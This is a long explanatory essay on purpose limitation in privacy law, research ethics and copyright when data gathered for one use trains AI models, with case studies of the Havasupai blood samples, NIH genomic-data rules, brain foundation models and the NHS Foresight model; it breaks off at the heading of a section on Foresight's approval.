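# Purpose limitation when data licensed for one use is used to train AI models

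## The rules on using data for a new purpose

Purpose limitation is a rule of privacy law that bars whoever collects personal data for a stated purpose from later using them in ways incompatible with that purpose. The rule is older than the web, but AI training has made it more important, because training requires very large amounts of text, images and recordings, and companies, hospitals and universities already hold such material that people gave them for other reasons. For example, someone uploads a picture of a friend to a website so that other people can look at it. Some years later, the company that runs the website copies the picture, along with millions of others, into a dataset and trains an image model on it. The picture is still on the page where it was uploaded, but the company is now also using it for a different purpose.

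During training, software feeds the model an example, compares the model's output with what the example contains, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. It then moves on to the next example. Each photograph makes tiny changes to parameters that every other photograph has also changed, so the finished model contains no file of the photograph that an engineer could find and return. Deleting the photograph from the dataset does not change a model that has already been trained. The sure way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it, which costs roughly as much as the first training.

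Models also memorise some examples closely enough to reproduce them. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May draft of amendments to EU privacy law from the body in which the member states' governments sit, includes a recital on sensitive data that models pick up by accident. The recital acknowledges that erasing memorised data may require re-engineering the model or may be technically impossible. In that case, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A regulator's most drastic remedy is model deletion, which means destroying the model as well as the data. Short of that, the law has to do most of what it can for the person in the picture before training starts.

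Three bodies of rules bear on the company's decision. In privacy law, the question is whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. In research ethics, it is whether people's consent or a review board's decision covers the new study. In contract and copyright law, it is whether the licence covers the new use. The rules also protect different people. If the uploader took the picture, she owns the copyright, while her friend has privacy rights because it shows his face. The company therefore can't rely on her licence to settle his privacy claims, or on his consent to copy her work.

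### Compatibility under the GDPR

The fullest privacy rule is in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its duties apply mainly to the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(b) requires the controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". In the GDPR, further processing means using data again after collecting them.

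The wording goes back to a 1995 directive. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of European regulators before the GDPR, explained it at length in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). A purpose is specified if the controller has defined it well enough to mark out what it will and will not do with the data, and explicit if the controller has stated it unambiguously. A legitimate purpose must also comply with the rest of the law, including discrimination law. The rule bans only incompatible uses, so a use that differs from the original purpose may still be allowed. The rule also covers personal data that are already public, so the company is still bound by it even though anyone could see the friend's picture.

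Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains how each works in practice.

- The link between the old purpose and the new. Auditing invoices after performing a contract is close to the original purpose; marketing is remote from it.
- The context of collection, in particular the relationship between the person and the controller. Where people confide in a doctor or a lawyer, compatibility is harder to show.
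- The nature of the data. Controllers need more caution with data on criminal convictions and with the special categories of Article 9, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation.
- The possible consequences for the person. Losing a benefit, a worse credit rating or public exposure all weigh heavily against the new use.
- Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation. Pseudonymised data carry codes in place of names and similar identifiers, and anyone with the extra information can still trace them to a person.

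The list is open and the factors have no fixed weights, so two careful lawyers can apply it to the same facts and disagree. Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, clarifies that the context includes people's reasonable expectations, given their relationship with the controller (*GDPR Recitals*). In a 2023 judgment that Helbing quotes, the EU's Court of Justice called for a "concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" between the purposes. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, now has its own test in Article 8A of the UK GDPR. Its factors are almost the same, but the third is the nature of the processing rather than the nature of the data.

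One of the Working Party's examples resembles the case of the photograph. A photo-sharing site promises its users that it will share their pictures only "with whom you want, when you want". Two years later it emails them a new policy, which says that unless they remove their photos within 30 days, the site will treat them as having licensed every picture for any purpose. Users must click "I accept" to continue browsing. The regulators judged the new use incompatible. Showing pictures to friends had no connection with unlimited use by the company, the promise had shaped what people expected, some pictures would be intimate or embarrassing, and users had few other services to turn to. The regulators doubted that a click obtained in this way could compensate for these problems. They accepted the new use in a companion example, where the manager of a small trekking company wants to put private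 holiday photos on the company's website. He asks each person in them for permission and uses only the pictures of those who give signed agreement.

Neither example involves training. A company could argue that training is milder than publication because no stranger looks at the picture, but a model that has memorised the picture may later produce it for a stranger. The opinion was also advisory and interpreted the earlier directive. Still, the regulators weighed much the same factors that Article 6(4) now lists, and a user who agreed to have a picture displayed has about as little reason to expect training as advertising.

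### A legal basis is a separate requirement

A controller also needs a legal basis for processing, which is one of the six grounds in Article 6(1): consent, the performance of a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interests. Legitimate interests does not require consent, but the controller must weigh its own interest or a third party's against the person's rights, and it cannot rely on this ground if those rights outweigh the interest.

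The two requirements are separate. Suppose the website relied on its contract with the uploader to display the picture. The contract does not cover training a model, because training is not necessary for displaying pictures, so the company relies on legitimate interests instead. If it passes the balancing test, it has a legal basis for training, but it must still show that training is compatible with display. The Working Party was firm that a controller cannot make an incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal ground for it. The European Commission's first proposal for the GDPR, in 2012, would have allowed this for every ground except the controller's legitimate interests. The Working Party asked legislators to delete that clause and add a list of factors for assessing compatibility, and the final Article 6(4) has such a list.

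The confusion persists partly because of the wording of Recital 50, under which a compatible use needs "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". Helbing calls this wording misleading. He argues that every use needs a legal basis, which may be the original one, but that the controller must check again that it fits and, if relying on legitimate interests, redo the balancing. Article 9 further restricts the use of sensitive data. An ordinary portrait is usually outside its special categories, but a company that processes faces to identify individuals is handling biometric data, and legitimate interests is not among the article's exceptions.

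Consent supplies a legal basis for the new use and, under Article 6(4), makes the compatibility test unnecessary. It must be given for specific purposes, in response to a request that is written in plain language and kept separate from other matters. The controller must be able to prove that the person agreed, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, a thesis on online advertising, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) doubted that consent protects people much in practice, because many people click "I agree" to any request. He had more confidence in rules that apply whether or not people consent, and he counted the limit on new purposes among them. Under Article 6(4), however, valid consent lifts that limit, so the protection depends heavily on how strictly regulators enforce the conditions for valid consent.

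A controller that plans to use data for a new purpose must also tell people before it starts. Article 13(3) of the Regulation covers data collected directly from the person, and Article 14(4) covers data from elsewhere, which would include the friend's picture that someone else uploaded. Notice gives people time to object or delete their material, but it does not make the new use compatible with the original purpose, as the 30-day email in the Working Party's example illustrates.

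### The exception for research

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific or historical research, for statistics, or for archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible if the controller applies the Article 89 safeguards, such as collecting no more data than the research requires. A company that could describe its training run as scientific research would not have to apply the five factors, so the definition of research matters a great deal.

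Helbing reports that the Court of Justice reads "scientific research" narrowly, excluding plain market research and product optimisation. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, issued draft guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research (EDPB, 2026). The guidelines set out six indicators, including a methodical approach, adherence to ethical standards, verifiability and independence (Digital Policy Alert, *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*, 2026). An activity that meets all six is presumed to qualify, and the controller has to make the case for any other. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines*, an activity can qualify even if it is done for profit, but internal analytics solely for marketing would not. Training a commercial image model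 falls somewhere between the two. A company that publishes nothing about its methods and lets nobody check its results will have trouble with verifiability at least. Research that qualifies still needs a legal basis.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would change the wording of Article 5(1)(b). William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new text, shows that research now not "considered to be incompatible" would become "compatible", "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this weakens purpose limitation, especially in combination with a broader definition of scientific research that could include commercial AI development. The concern about the definition seems stronger than the concern about the new wording. In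 its draft guidelines, the Board already interprets the current text as exempting researchers from the compatibility test, so the new wording alone changes little, while a loose definition would let far more companies qualify as researchers. The Council of the EU tried to tighten the definition in its May draft, under which a controller's own declaration that it is doing research would not be enough.

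The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They refused to narrow the definition of personal data and added provisions on the lawful ground for AI training (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). Companies could train on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, and people would have a right to object (Rudl, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). According to Rudl, the European Parliament should have its own position in February. The two institutions can negotiate only after that.

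The sharpest criticism is in *AI* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb, which reads the new AI article as presuming that a company's interest prevails, even for data that people entered decades ago. The May draft was more guarded because it excluded cases where the person's interests override the company's. But this dispute is about legal basis, and a clause that lets companies rely on legitimate interests for training does not in itself make training compatible with display. Unless the final law or the courts treat it as doing so, the company with the old photographs would still have to deal with Article 6(4).

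### Origins, and the American approach

Purpose limitation is about fifty years old. In 1973 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a resolution on private-sector data banks. As the Article 29 Working Party recounts, it barred the use of stored information for other purposes without "appropriate authorisation". A second resolution, in 1974, was more lenient, letting governments change the purpose if a law or a competent authority allowed it. In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted privacy guidelines under which an organisation should specify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and again whenever they change. Later uses must not be incompatible with the original purposes, unless the person consents or the law authorises them. The Council of Europe's Convention 108, which opened for signature in 1981, put the word "incompatible"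 into a treaty, and the EU's 1995 directive added that purposes must be explicit.

The United States belongs to the OECD, but Congress has never made purpose limitation a general rule for private companies. Federal statutes restrict new uses of particular kinds of data, such as health care providers' patient records and federal agencies' files, and some states, including California, have broader laws. For other data, federal law relies largely on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A company that promises to use data for one purpose and then uses it for another may have deceived its customers, and the Commission can act against it.

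The Working Party's example of a photo-sharing site shows how much the European and American approaches differ. In Europe, the site's promise to share pictures only "with whom you want, when you want" was one consideration among several, and the case against the site would have been fairly strong without it. An American regulator would base its case on the promise. If the site had promised nothing, or had reserved broad rights from the start, the regulator would have a much weaker case, and companies' lawyers draft privacy policies with that in mind.

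### Consent to research, and the scope of a licence

Researchers work under a separate set of rules, which grew out of medicine. Secondary use means using data or samples in a study other than the one they were gathered for. Whether it is allowed depends first on what the consent form told participants about later studies. Some forms ask for broad consent, which participants give in advance to a described range of future research. If the form does not cover the new study, the researcher normally goes to a review board, a committee that checks research on people before it begins. The board may require the researcher to ask participants for new consent, or it may waive consent, typically because the risk is low and finding everyone again is impracticable. US regulations set detailed conditions for such waivers.

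Consent to take part in a study is different from consent under the GDPR, as the Council's May draft also notes. A hospital might process records under its public task, without needing GDPR consent, and still owe its patients a choice about taking part. The reverse also happens. The larger gap is that boards mostly review work that universities, hospitals and public funders treat as research. When a company trains a commercial product on its customers' photographs, usually no board reviews the plan.

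Contract and copyright law start from ownership. Copyright lets the author of a work forbid others to copy it. A licence is the owner's permission for uses she could otherwise forbid, and its scope is the set of uses it permits. On most platforms the licence is a clause in the terms of service, the contract that users accept when they join. Typically the user keeps the copyright and lets the company host, copy and display the work, often in order to "operate and improve" the service. Courts decide whether improving a service includes training a model on its contents by interpreting the wording and circumstances of the particular licence.

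Using data beyond the terms of its licence is not automatically unlawful. Training involves copying, but copyright has exceptions, such as fair use in the United States and the EU's rules on text and data mining, and a company may rely on one of them when its licence doesn't cover training. However, a customer who promised not to use a database for some purpose may be in breach of contract even where copyright law would have excused the copying. Neither copyright nor contract law helps the friend in the picture, who owns no copyright and signed no contract.

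Copyright law and the GDPR differ most in how they treat permission given after the data has been used. A copyright owner can forgive past copying and license it retroactively, usually for money. Consent under the GDPR takes effect only when a person gives it, so earlier unlawful processing remains unlawful.

| Body of rules | Whom it protects | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Does consent cure a breach? |
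|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | The person whom the data are about | In the EU, a controller's use of personal data for a new purpose; in the US, mostly a broken promise | Data protection authorities and courts in the EU; the Federal Trade Commission and the states in the US | Only for the future. Valid consent permits the new use from then on |
| Research ethics | The people who took part in a study or gave samples | A new study that the original consent may not cover | Review boards, research institutions, funders and, where regulations apply, government agencies | Only for the future. New consent lets the study go ahead, and a board can sometimes waive it |
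| Contract and copyright law | The owner of the work, or the other party to the contract | A use outside the licence or against the contract's terms | The owner or contracting party, by suing | Largely yes. The owner can license past use and give up the claim |

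## Blood samples given for diabetes research: the Havasupai case

The best-known American dispute over secondary use involves the Havasupai, a Native American tribe who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon and had about 650 registered members in 2010. In 1989 one of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin suspected that genes and diet were both involved, and he brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist at the university, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Martin told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately she prepared a grant application to study schizophrenia in the tribe, and it succeeded.

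### What the donors agreed to

In 1990 Martin wrote to the Tribal Council describing a project with three parts: nutrition classes, diabetes screening, and a search for gene variants linked to the disease. Blood collection began that June. More than a hundred people signed a form agreeing that the purpose of a project called "Medical Genetics at Havasupai" was "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The fullest published account, Drabiak-Syed's *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (2010), relies mainly on the report of an investigation that the university and the tribe later commissioned together.

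The spoken explanation was narrower. Kevin Zuerlein, the psychiatrist who took the first samples, recalled telling donors that the project was about diabetes, though he also recalled mentioning schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases. Daniel Benyshek, who took over in 1991, noticed that people were reluctant to sign anything and asked only for spoken consent. He told each donor that the study was about diabetes. He later called the missing forms a mistake. Markow maintained that Benyshek had collected forms, which must have gone missing when she moved to another university. The court dates the blood draws to 1990–92 and Drabiak-Syed to 1990–94, but both put the number of donors at more than 200.

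Markow argued that the form allowed her to study any disease or behavioural health problem among the Havasupai. If Benyshek's account is right, a large share of the donors never saw the form she relied on. Even for those who signed it, the wording covers research on schizophrenia much better than research on their ancestors' migration from Asia, which does not concern a disease or behavioural health problem.

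The university's review board did not catch the mismatch between the study it approved and the one the donors believed they were in. The first Havasupai project it approved was Markow's proposal on schizophrenia, and by then the team had already been drawing blood for a whole summer.

The diabetes work ended quickly. In November 1991 Markow reported that tribe members varied too little genetically for genes to explain the spread of the disease. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere went on using the samples for other purposes. Drabiak-Syed counts 23 papers, articles and dissertations based on the blood, 15 of them on schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. The form had also promised that the research would take place at Arizona State and that "all information" would stay private. Markow sent samples, some with identifiers attached, to other universities and to a commercial laboratory.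 She answered that the information had stayed at the university because the books linking codes to names had stayed in her office.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at the university, attended a doctoral student's defence of a dissertation that used the samples. She asked whether he had the donors' permission and got an equivocal answer. In May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation. The university then offered an outside investigation, and in December the lawyer Stephen Hart delivered a 152-page report. Tilousi and 51 other tribe members sued in February 2004, and the tribe sued in March.

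No court decided whether the donors' consent covered the later studies. In 2005 a federal judge dismissed the claim for lack of informed consent, reasoning that the donors had agreed to a blood draw and knew what it involved, so even a lie about its purpose would not invalidate their consent. The judge also dismissed the privacy claims because the donors had given the blood voluntarily and for research. Drabiak-Syed criticises the ruling for treating consent to the blood draw as consent to the research. In her view, the judge should have looked to the federal research regulations, which require researchers to explain a study's purposes, even though donors cannot sue under those regulations directly.

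Claims for negligence and emotional distress survived and went back to state court. A judge there dismissed both cases on procedural grounds because the plaintiffs had not given enough facts to support the sums in their letters of claim, which was $50 million in the tribe's case. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal in November 2008, and the parties settled in March 2010.

The university's governing board paid 41 plaintiffs $700,000, or about $17,000 each. In their first letter, in 2003, the individual members had asked for $45,000 each. The university also had to return the remaining blood and the research documents derived from it, end its review board's approvals for work on the samples, and list everyone to whom it had sent them. In a joint press release, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology and plans to raise money together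 for a clinic and a high school. Thirty-two of the donors had died by then. Drabiak-Syed reports that getting the blood back for burial mattered more to the tribe than any other term of the settlement.

### Why the harm was to a group

The tribe's traditions place its origin in the Grand Canyon, but the migration research placed it in Asia. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* connects the traditional account to the tribe's sovereignty and its claim to be the Canyon's guardian, so the tribe saw the research as more than an insult to its religion. The work on schizophrenia and inbreeding did a different kind of damage, because claims about the tribe's health affect every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood. In her 1991 grant application, Markow put the rate of schizophrenia among the Havasupai at 7%, against 1% elsewhere. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services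 in the village said he knew of no study that could establish such a figure.

For this reason, individual consent would not have solved the whole problem. A donor can accept risks to herself, but she cannot accept them for her cousins. Removing her name doesn't protect them either, because the published finding is about the Havasupai and makes little sense without the tribe's name. The article *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* identifies the same gap in research on other populations' DNA, where sample collections that keep the group's identity can stigmatise the group. It adds that using samples in ways the donors did not expect breaches their trust even if nobody can identify them.

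The breach of trust also had medical consequences. The members' lawyers wrote in 2003 that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the health clinic or give blood for their own diagnosis. About half of the tribe's men and women had diabetes, so this fear could have done more physical harm than anything in the papers.

### Secondary use under the Common Rule

The US rules on such reuse are in the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations on research with human subjects that many departments share. It covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. It normally does not cover studies that companies pay for themselves, although the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. Some universities choose to apply the Common Rule to all their research.

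A study must also involve human subjects. The University of North Carolina's guide *Final (Revised) Common Rule* gives the current definition. A living person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information or samples by interacting with that person and then uses them. So is a living person whose *identifiable* private information or identifiable samples the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. A researcher who takes old samples out of a freezer never meets the donors, so only the second condition can apply. Samples are identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose they are, or if the donor's identity comes with them. A determined outsider might be able to identify donors whom the investigator could not readily identify. Drabiak-Syed notes that researchers with a reference sample can match coded genetic data to a person using only 75 common points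 of variation in the DNA.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which interprets the rule for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has applied the definition to coded material. Under OHRP's *Coded Private Information or Specimens Use in Research* (2008), research on coded samples does not involve human subjects if nobody collected the samples for the present study by interacting with the donors and the investigators cannot readily identify the donors, for example because the keyholder has agreed not to release the key.

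Drabiak-Syed writes that coded samples, as Arizona State used them, fall outside the rule. The facts she reports suggest otherwise, because the student whose dissertation Tilousi challenged had received samples with identifiers and could consult the code books. But Markow could easily have locked up the key and sent out only coded samples. The student could then have written the same dissertation, and under the 2008 guidance nobody would have had to ask the Havasupai for permission.

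In 2015 HHS and other departments proposed to close this gap by treating research on any human biological sample as research on a human subject, whether or not anyone could identify the donor. HHS (2017) dropped the idea in the final rule after many researchers and institutions objected. Instead, consent forms must now tell participants whether researchers might remove identifiers and reuse the material without asking again.

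The revised rule also exempts some research on identifiable data. In the Social Security Administration's version of the text, secondary research needs no consent if the information or samples are publicly available, or if the investigator records the information without readily revealing who the subjects are and does not contact or re-identify them. Another exemption covers certain uses of patient records that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already regulates.

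For identifiable data outside the exemptions, a researcher can seek consent for the particular study, ask a review board for a waiver, or rely on broad consent, which the 2017 revision added as an option. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) requires a request for broad consent to describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover them. The request must also state what material researchers may use and for how long, whether they may share it, and with what kinds of institutions. Unless researchers plan to tell participants about each study, the request must warn participants that they won't be told about particular studies, including some they might have refused. If someone declines, a review board cannot later waive consent for the same reuse. The Havasupai form would probably fail the first requirement for the migration work,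 since few people would expect a study of "behavioral/medical disorders" to trace their ancestors.

A data set can leave the rule's protection, as in the following example. Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant makes EEG recordings of volunteers with epilepsy, using electrodes on the scalp to pick up the brain's electrical activity.

1. The laboratory records the volunteers with their consent, for research on epilepsy. The rule applies in full.
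2. It replaces their names with codes and keeps the key. The rule still covers its own work, because it can identify everyone.
3. It gives the coded recordings to a second laboratory, which agrees never to ask for the key. The second laboratory is no longer studying human subjects, so under the Common Rule it can study mood or intelligence without new consent or a board's review.
4. Someone posts the recordings on a public website. Researchers who download them can rely on the exemption for publicly available information, even if a few volunteers turn out to be identifiable.
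5. A company with no federal support downloads the recordings and trains a commercial model. The rule does not reach the company, and would not reach it even if the files had names on them.

If the original form promised research on epilepsy only, the first laboratory breaks its promise when it shares the recordings for any other purpose. The recipients may never have seen the form. European law would apply to the data for longer, because the GDPR still treats coded records as personal data, at least for anyone who can access the key, and its presumption in favour of research does not remove the need for a legal basis.

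### The NIH notice on generative models

Funders can use contracts to add some protections that the Common Rule lacks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, keeps much of the human genomic data from research it funds in controlled-access repositories. Researchers must apply to use the data, describe their project and sign an agreement. A data access committee then checks the project against any limits in the donors' consent, such as a restriction to research on one disease.

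Generative AI made it unclear what happens to those limits after training. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) classified a generative model, including its parameters, as a "data derivative" of the controlled data, so the model falls under the same agreement as the data. Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. Pasting controlled data into a public AI tool also breaks the agreement.

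This is strict, because a university normally expects to publish its models and keep them. It also helps enforce limits on purpose. If donors limited their DNA to diabetes research, someone who obtained a model trained on it could otherwise adapt the model to study schizophrenia without handling their DNA sequences. Because NIH treats the model's parameters as a derivative of the data, the agreement covers them too, and a user without approval cannot lawfully get the model from someone who has signed.

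NIH's stated concern is narrower. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published that May, described the restrictions as a temporary pause and asked for ways to stop models from memorising and leaking genomic data. If engineers solve the leakage problem, NIH's reason for the pause would no longer apply, but the donors' limits on purpose would still matter, because a model that doesn't leak anyone's DNA can still be used for research the donors would have refused.

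NIH has since proposed wider changes in a draft policy published in December (NIH, 2025). Controlled access would extend to more types of data, including genomic data and images of the face or head, unless participants explicitly agreed to open sharing and the institution judges the risk very low. For other data, institutions would have to consider whether the information might cause "group harm", a criterion that closely fits the Havasupai case. Researchers could share genomic data from samples collected after 2015 only with consent for use and sharing that is consistent with the Common Rule's provision on broad consent.

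The draft's requirements do not mention generative models, so they do not change the 2025 restrictions. Comments closed in March 2026, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a list of regulatory changes updated in November, still lists the draft as under consideration. Meanwhile, demand for old data has grown. In October, NIH (2026) announced a programme with the Department of Energy and others to use existing biomedical data resources for models that predict how cells and biological systems respond to disease and treatment.

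### Brain foundation models

The EEG example is close to current practice. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose models that developers train on large collections of brain recordings and then adapt to many tasks. Older models learned from labelled examples of one thing, such as seizures. Developers of a brain foundation model instead hide a short stretch of a recording and train the model to predict it from what comes before and after. This needs no labels, so almost any recording will do, whatever the original researchers were studying.

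The recordings come from public clinical and research data sets, some of them decades old, and from the private data of headset and implant companies. Developers often combine the two, so one model may be trained on recordings from a patient who agreed to a seizure study, a volunteer who agreed to any future research, and a customer who accepted the terms of service for a sleep headband. Since recordings are as hard to remove from a trained model as photographs are, the developer has to respect the seizure patient's limits when choosing which data sets to include.

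Foundation models also make it harder to consent to a purpose, because their developers do not know all the purposes at the time of training. Hanley and colleagues list uses for brain models in clinical care, neurotechnology, neuroscience and the training of other AI systems. Piramidal is already piloting a model in intensive care at the Cleveland Clinic, and Muse has put models in its EEG headbands. Someone asked today to consent to "training a brain model" would be agreeing to something even wider than "behavioral/medical disorders". Hanley and colleagues argue that copyright and ownership, which dominate arguments about text and images, suit brain data poorly, and they propose stewardship, dignity and collective governance instead. They seem right about ownership, which offers the volunteers little if the laboratory holds the rights in its data set. It is less clear who would govern collectively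 on behalf of thousands of unconnected patients.

NIH's draft policy would help with new head scans. For data already shared, it would require institutions to assess the risk but not to add controls, and developers can already download the older public data sets.

### The case against strict consent

Many researchers think that protections like these already cost too much. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that poorer institutions cannot meet the security standards for controlled data, which in effect prevent sharing. Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, who leads large long-term studies whose data thousands of investigators use each year, supported protecting participants but called full compliance by every institution disproportionately burdensome. But both objected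 to the cost of security, and a cheaper standard would meet much of their complaint without weakening consent.

The argument against asking donors again is stronger. People move, and some die, as 32 of the Havasupai donors had. Those who reply and agree may differ from those who don't, which can bias the results. In a 2003 case about a genetic test, a federal court in Florida refused to make researchers disclose their economic interests to donors, partly because it feared giving donors "dead hand" control over research. Requiring new consent would do the most harm to research on rare conditions. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease affects about one person in a million each year, so it would be hard to collect enough brain recordings to train a model on that disease alone. A model pretrained on recordings from other people might need very few cases. BrainWave, one such model described by Hanley and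 colleagues, learned to detect early Alzheimer's disease after fine-tuning on five examples. If every contributor had to consent again to each new use, models like this would be very hard to build.

Broad consent avoids most of that burden because researchers ask only once. It suits people who are happy to support medical research in general, but it is weak where particular topics are sensitive. NIH's *Arizona State University Case*, a set of slides from its bioethics course, uses the Havasupai dispute to teach this limit and suggests extra restrictions for some donor groups. A consent form can name excluded topics, and a repository can record them. Doing this at the start takes far less work than tracing donors twenty years later.

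Tribal or community review deals with harm to the group, which no individual can authorise. The drawback is that a council can block research that some of its members want to join. In the Havasupai case, Martin took the diabetes project to the Tribal Council at the start, but nobody went back to the council when the purpose changed. A one-time review would have failed in the same way. A tribe with a government can review each new use. Epilepsy patients in a public data set have no equivalent body, though a patients' organisation might do part of the job.

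Data access committees seem the best of the three for material that already exists, because they check each new project against the original consent without contacting anyone. They depend on researchers keeping to their stated plans, and the Government Accountability Office has recommended that NIH proactively monitor users' compliance with its security rules. An approval can also be too vague about AI. In England, a dispute over NHS records arose when researchers used data released for pandemic research to train a general model. The American Medical Informatics Association (2026) has urged NIH to support AI development inside controlled-access environments. Researchers would run their code where the data is held, and the repository could decide whether to release the finished model. This would make NIH's ban on sharing models easier to relax, since a committee could consider each model's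 intended uses along with the risk of leaks. Controlled access does not protect recordings already on public websites, because developers don't have to apply to a committee to use them.

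## Pandemic health records used to train a model: Foresight

Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a person's medical history. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained it on the records of about 57 million people, roughly the population of England. They worked inside the Secure Data Environment of NHS England, which runs the health service there. Approved researchers can analyse patient records on this platform but cannot take them away, and the finished model has stayed there too. Foresight therefore had most of the protection that controlled access can give. The dispute is about purpose, because family doctors (GPs) had supplied some of the records for work on Covid-19 only.

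### How the model works

The first Foresight was a local project, trained on data from 1.5 million patients of King's College Hospital, according to the team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025). *TWICE* (2026), a paper on a similar model for intensive care, describes how software extracted disorders, procedures and other concepts from clinical notes and placed them on a timeline for each patient, and how the model learned to predict the next concept.

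The national version uses codes instead of notes. The health service records a standard code for each diagnosis, operation or medicine a patient receives. *Foresight-SDE*, the team's poster, reports that the model has a vocabulary of about 40,000 codes. ZME Science reports that the team based the model on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for others to adapt. It is trained much like a chatbot, but on medical events rather than words.

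1. The software gives the model the start of one patient's history, such as a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, a prescription for metformin and a flu vaccination.
2. The model assigns a probability to every code in its vocabulary.
3. The software checks which event came next in the record and adjusts the parameters to make that code more probable.
4. It moves one event along the history and repeats the process, then goes on to other patients.

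As with brain recordings, nobody has to label the data. After training, a researcher can enter a patient's history and get the likelihood of any outcome in the vocabulary. Models of this kind can also generate a possible future by drawing one event, adding it to the history and running again. If a researcher generates a thousand futures for the same patient, the share that contain a stroke is an estimate of the patient's stroke risk.

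NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, while the poster reports 13 billion events from 51 million patients. American developers have since trained CoMET on 118 million patients from 310 health systems, according to *TWICE*. Delphi-2M, a British counterpart, was trained on 0.4 million volunteers in the UK Biobank study. Foresight's designers wanted data on a whole population partly so they could test the model on small ethnic groups and rare diseases.

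They also wanted one model for many questions. The project's entry in a public register, HDR UK's *CCU078*, explains that earlier pandemic models each answered a narrow question, such as a patient's risk of dying after admission to hospital with Covid-19, and adapted badly to new ones. Foresight was meant to predict illness, hospital admission and death for "all diseases in all individuals". This generality was attractive, but it made it hard to say that the model was for Covid research.

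### Records collected for Covid-19

In England, each GP practice is the controller of its patients' records, and its partners decide what to share (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026). In 2020, the pandemic led the health secretary to direct a national collection of these records, called General Practice Extraction Service Data for Pandemic Planning and Research. The collection holds the coded GP history of every patient in England except those who had registered an objection with their practice, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by medConfidential, a group that campaigns on the privacy of medical records.

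Nobody asked the other patients for consent, so their main protection was the limit on how their data could be used. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* says that the original direction "only applies to the collection and use of data for COVID-19 purposes". A guide for researchers, UK LLC's *General Practice Extraction Service (GPES) Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (GDPPR)*, lists this limit first among its restrictions.

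The purpose also determines whether patients' opt-outs apply. Patients can register a national opt-out from the use of their records beyond their own care, but NHS England did not apply it to pandemic work. medConfidential accepts that exception. But if Foresight was not pandemic work, the exception did not cover it, and NHS England should have decided whether to leave out the people who had opted out. That decision would now come too late for the model already trained.

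The register entry for Foresight lists 29 data sets that the project accessed, including the Covid GP collection and records of hospital admissions, dispensed medicines, maternity care and mental health services. ZME Science reports that the project used eight data sets for training.

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said in June 2025 that they had not known about the training. RCGP (2025) complained that patients' data might be in use "beyond its scope", and David Wrigley of the BMA told the doctors' magazine Pulse that it was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

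### How the project got approval

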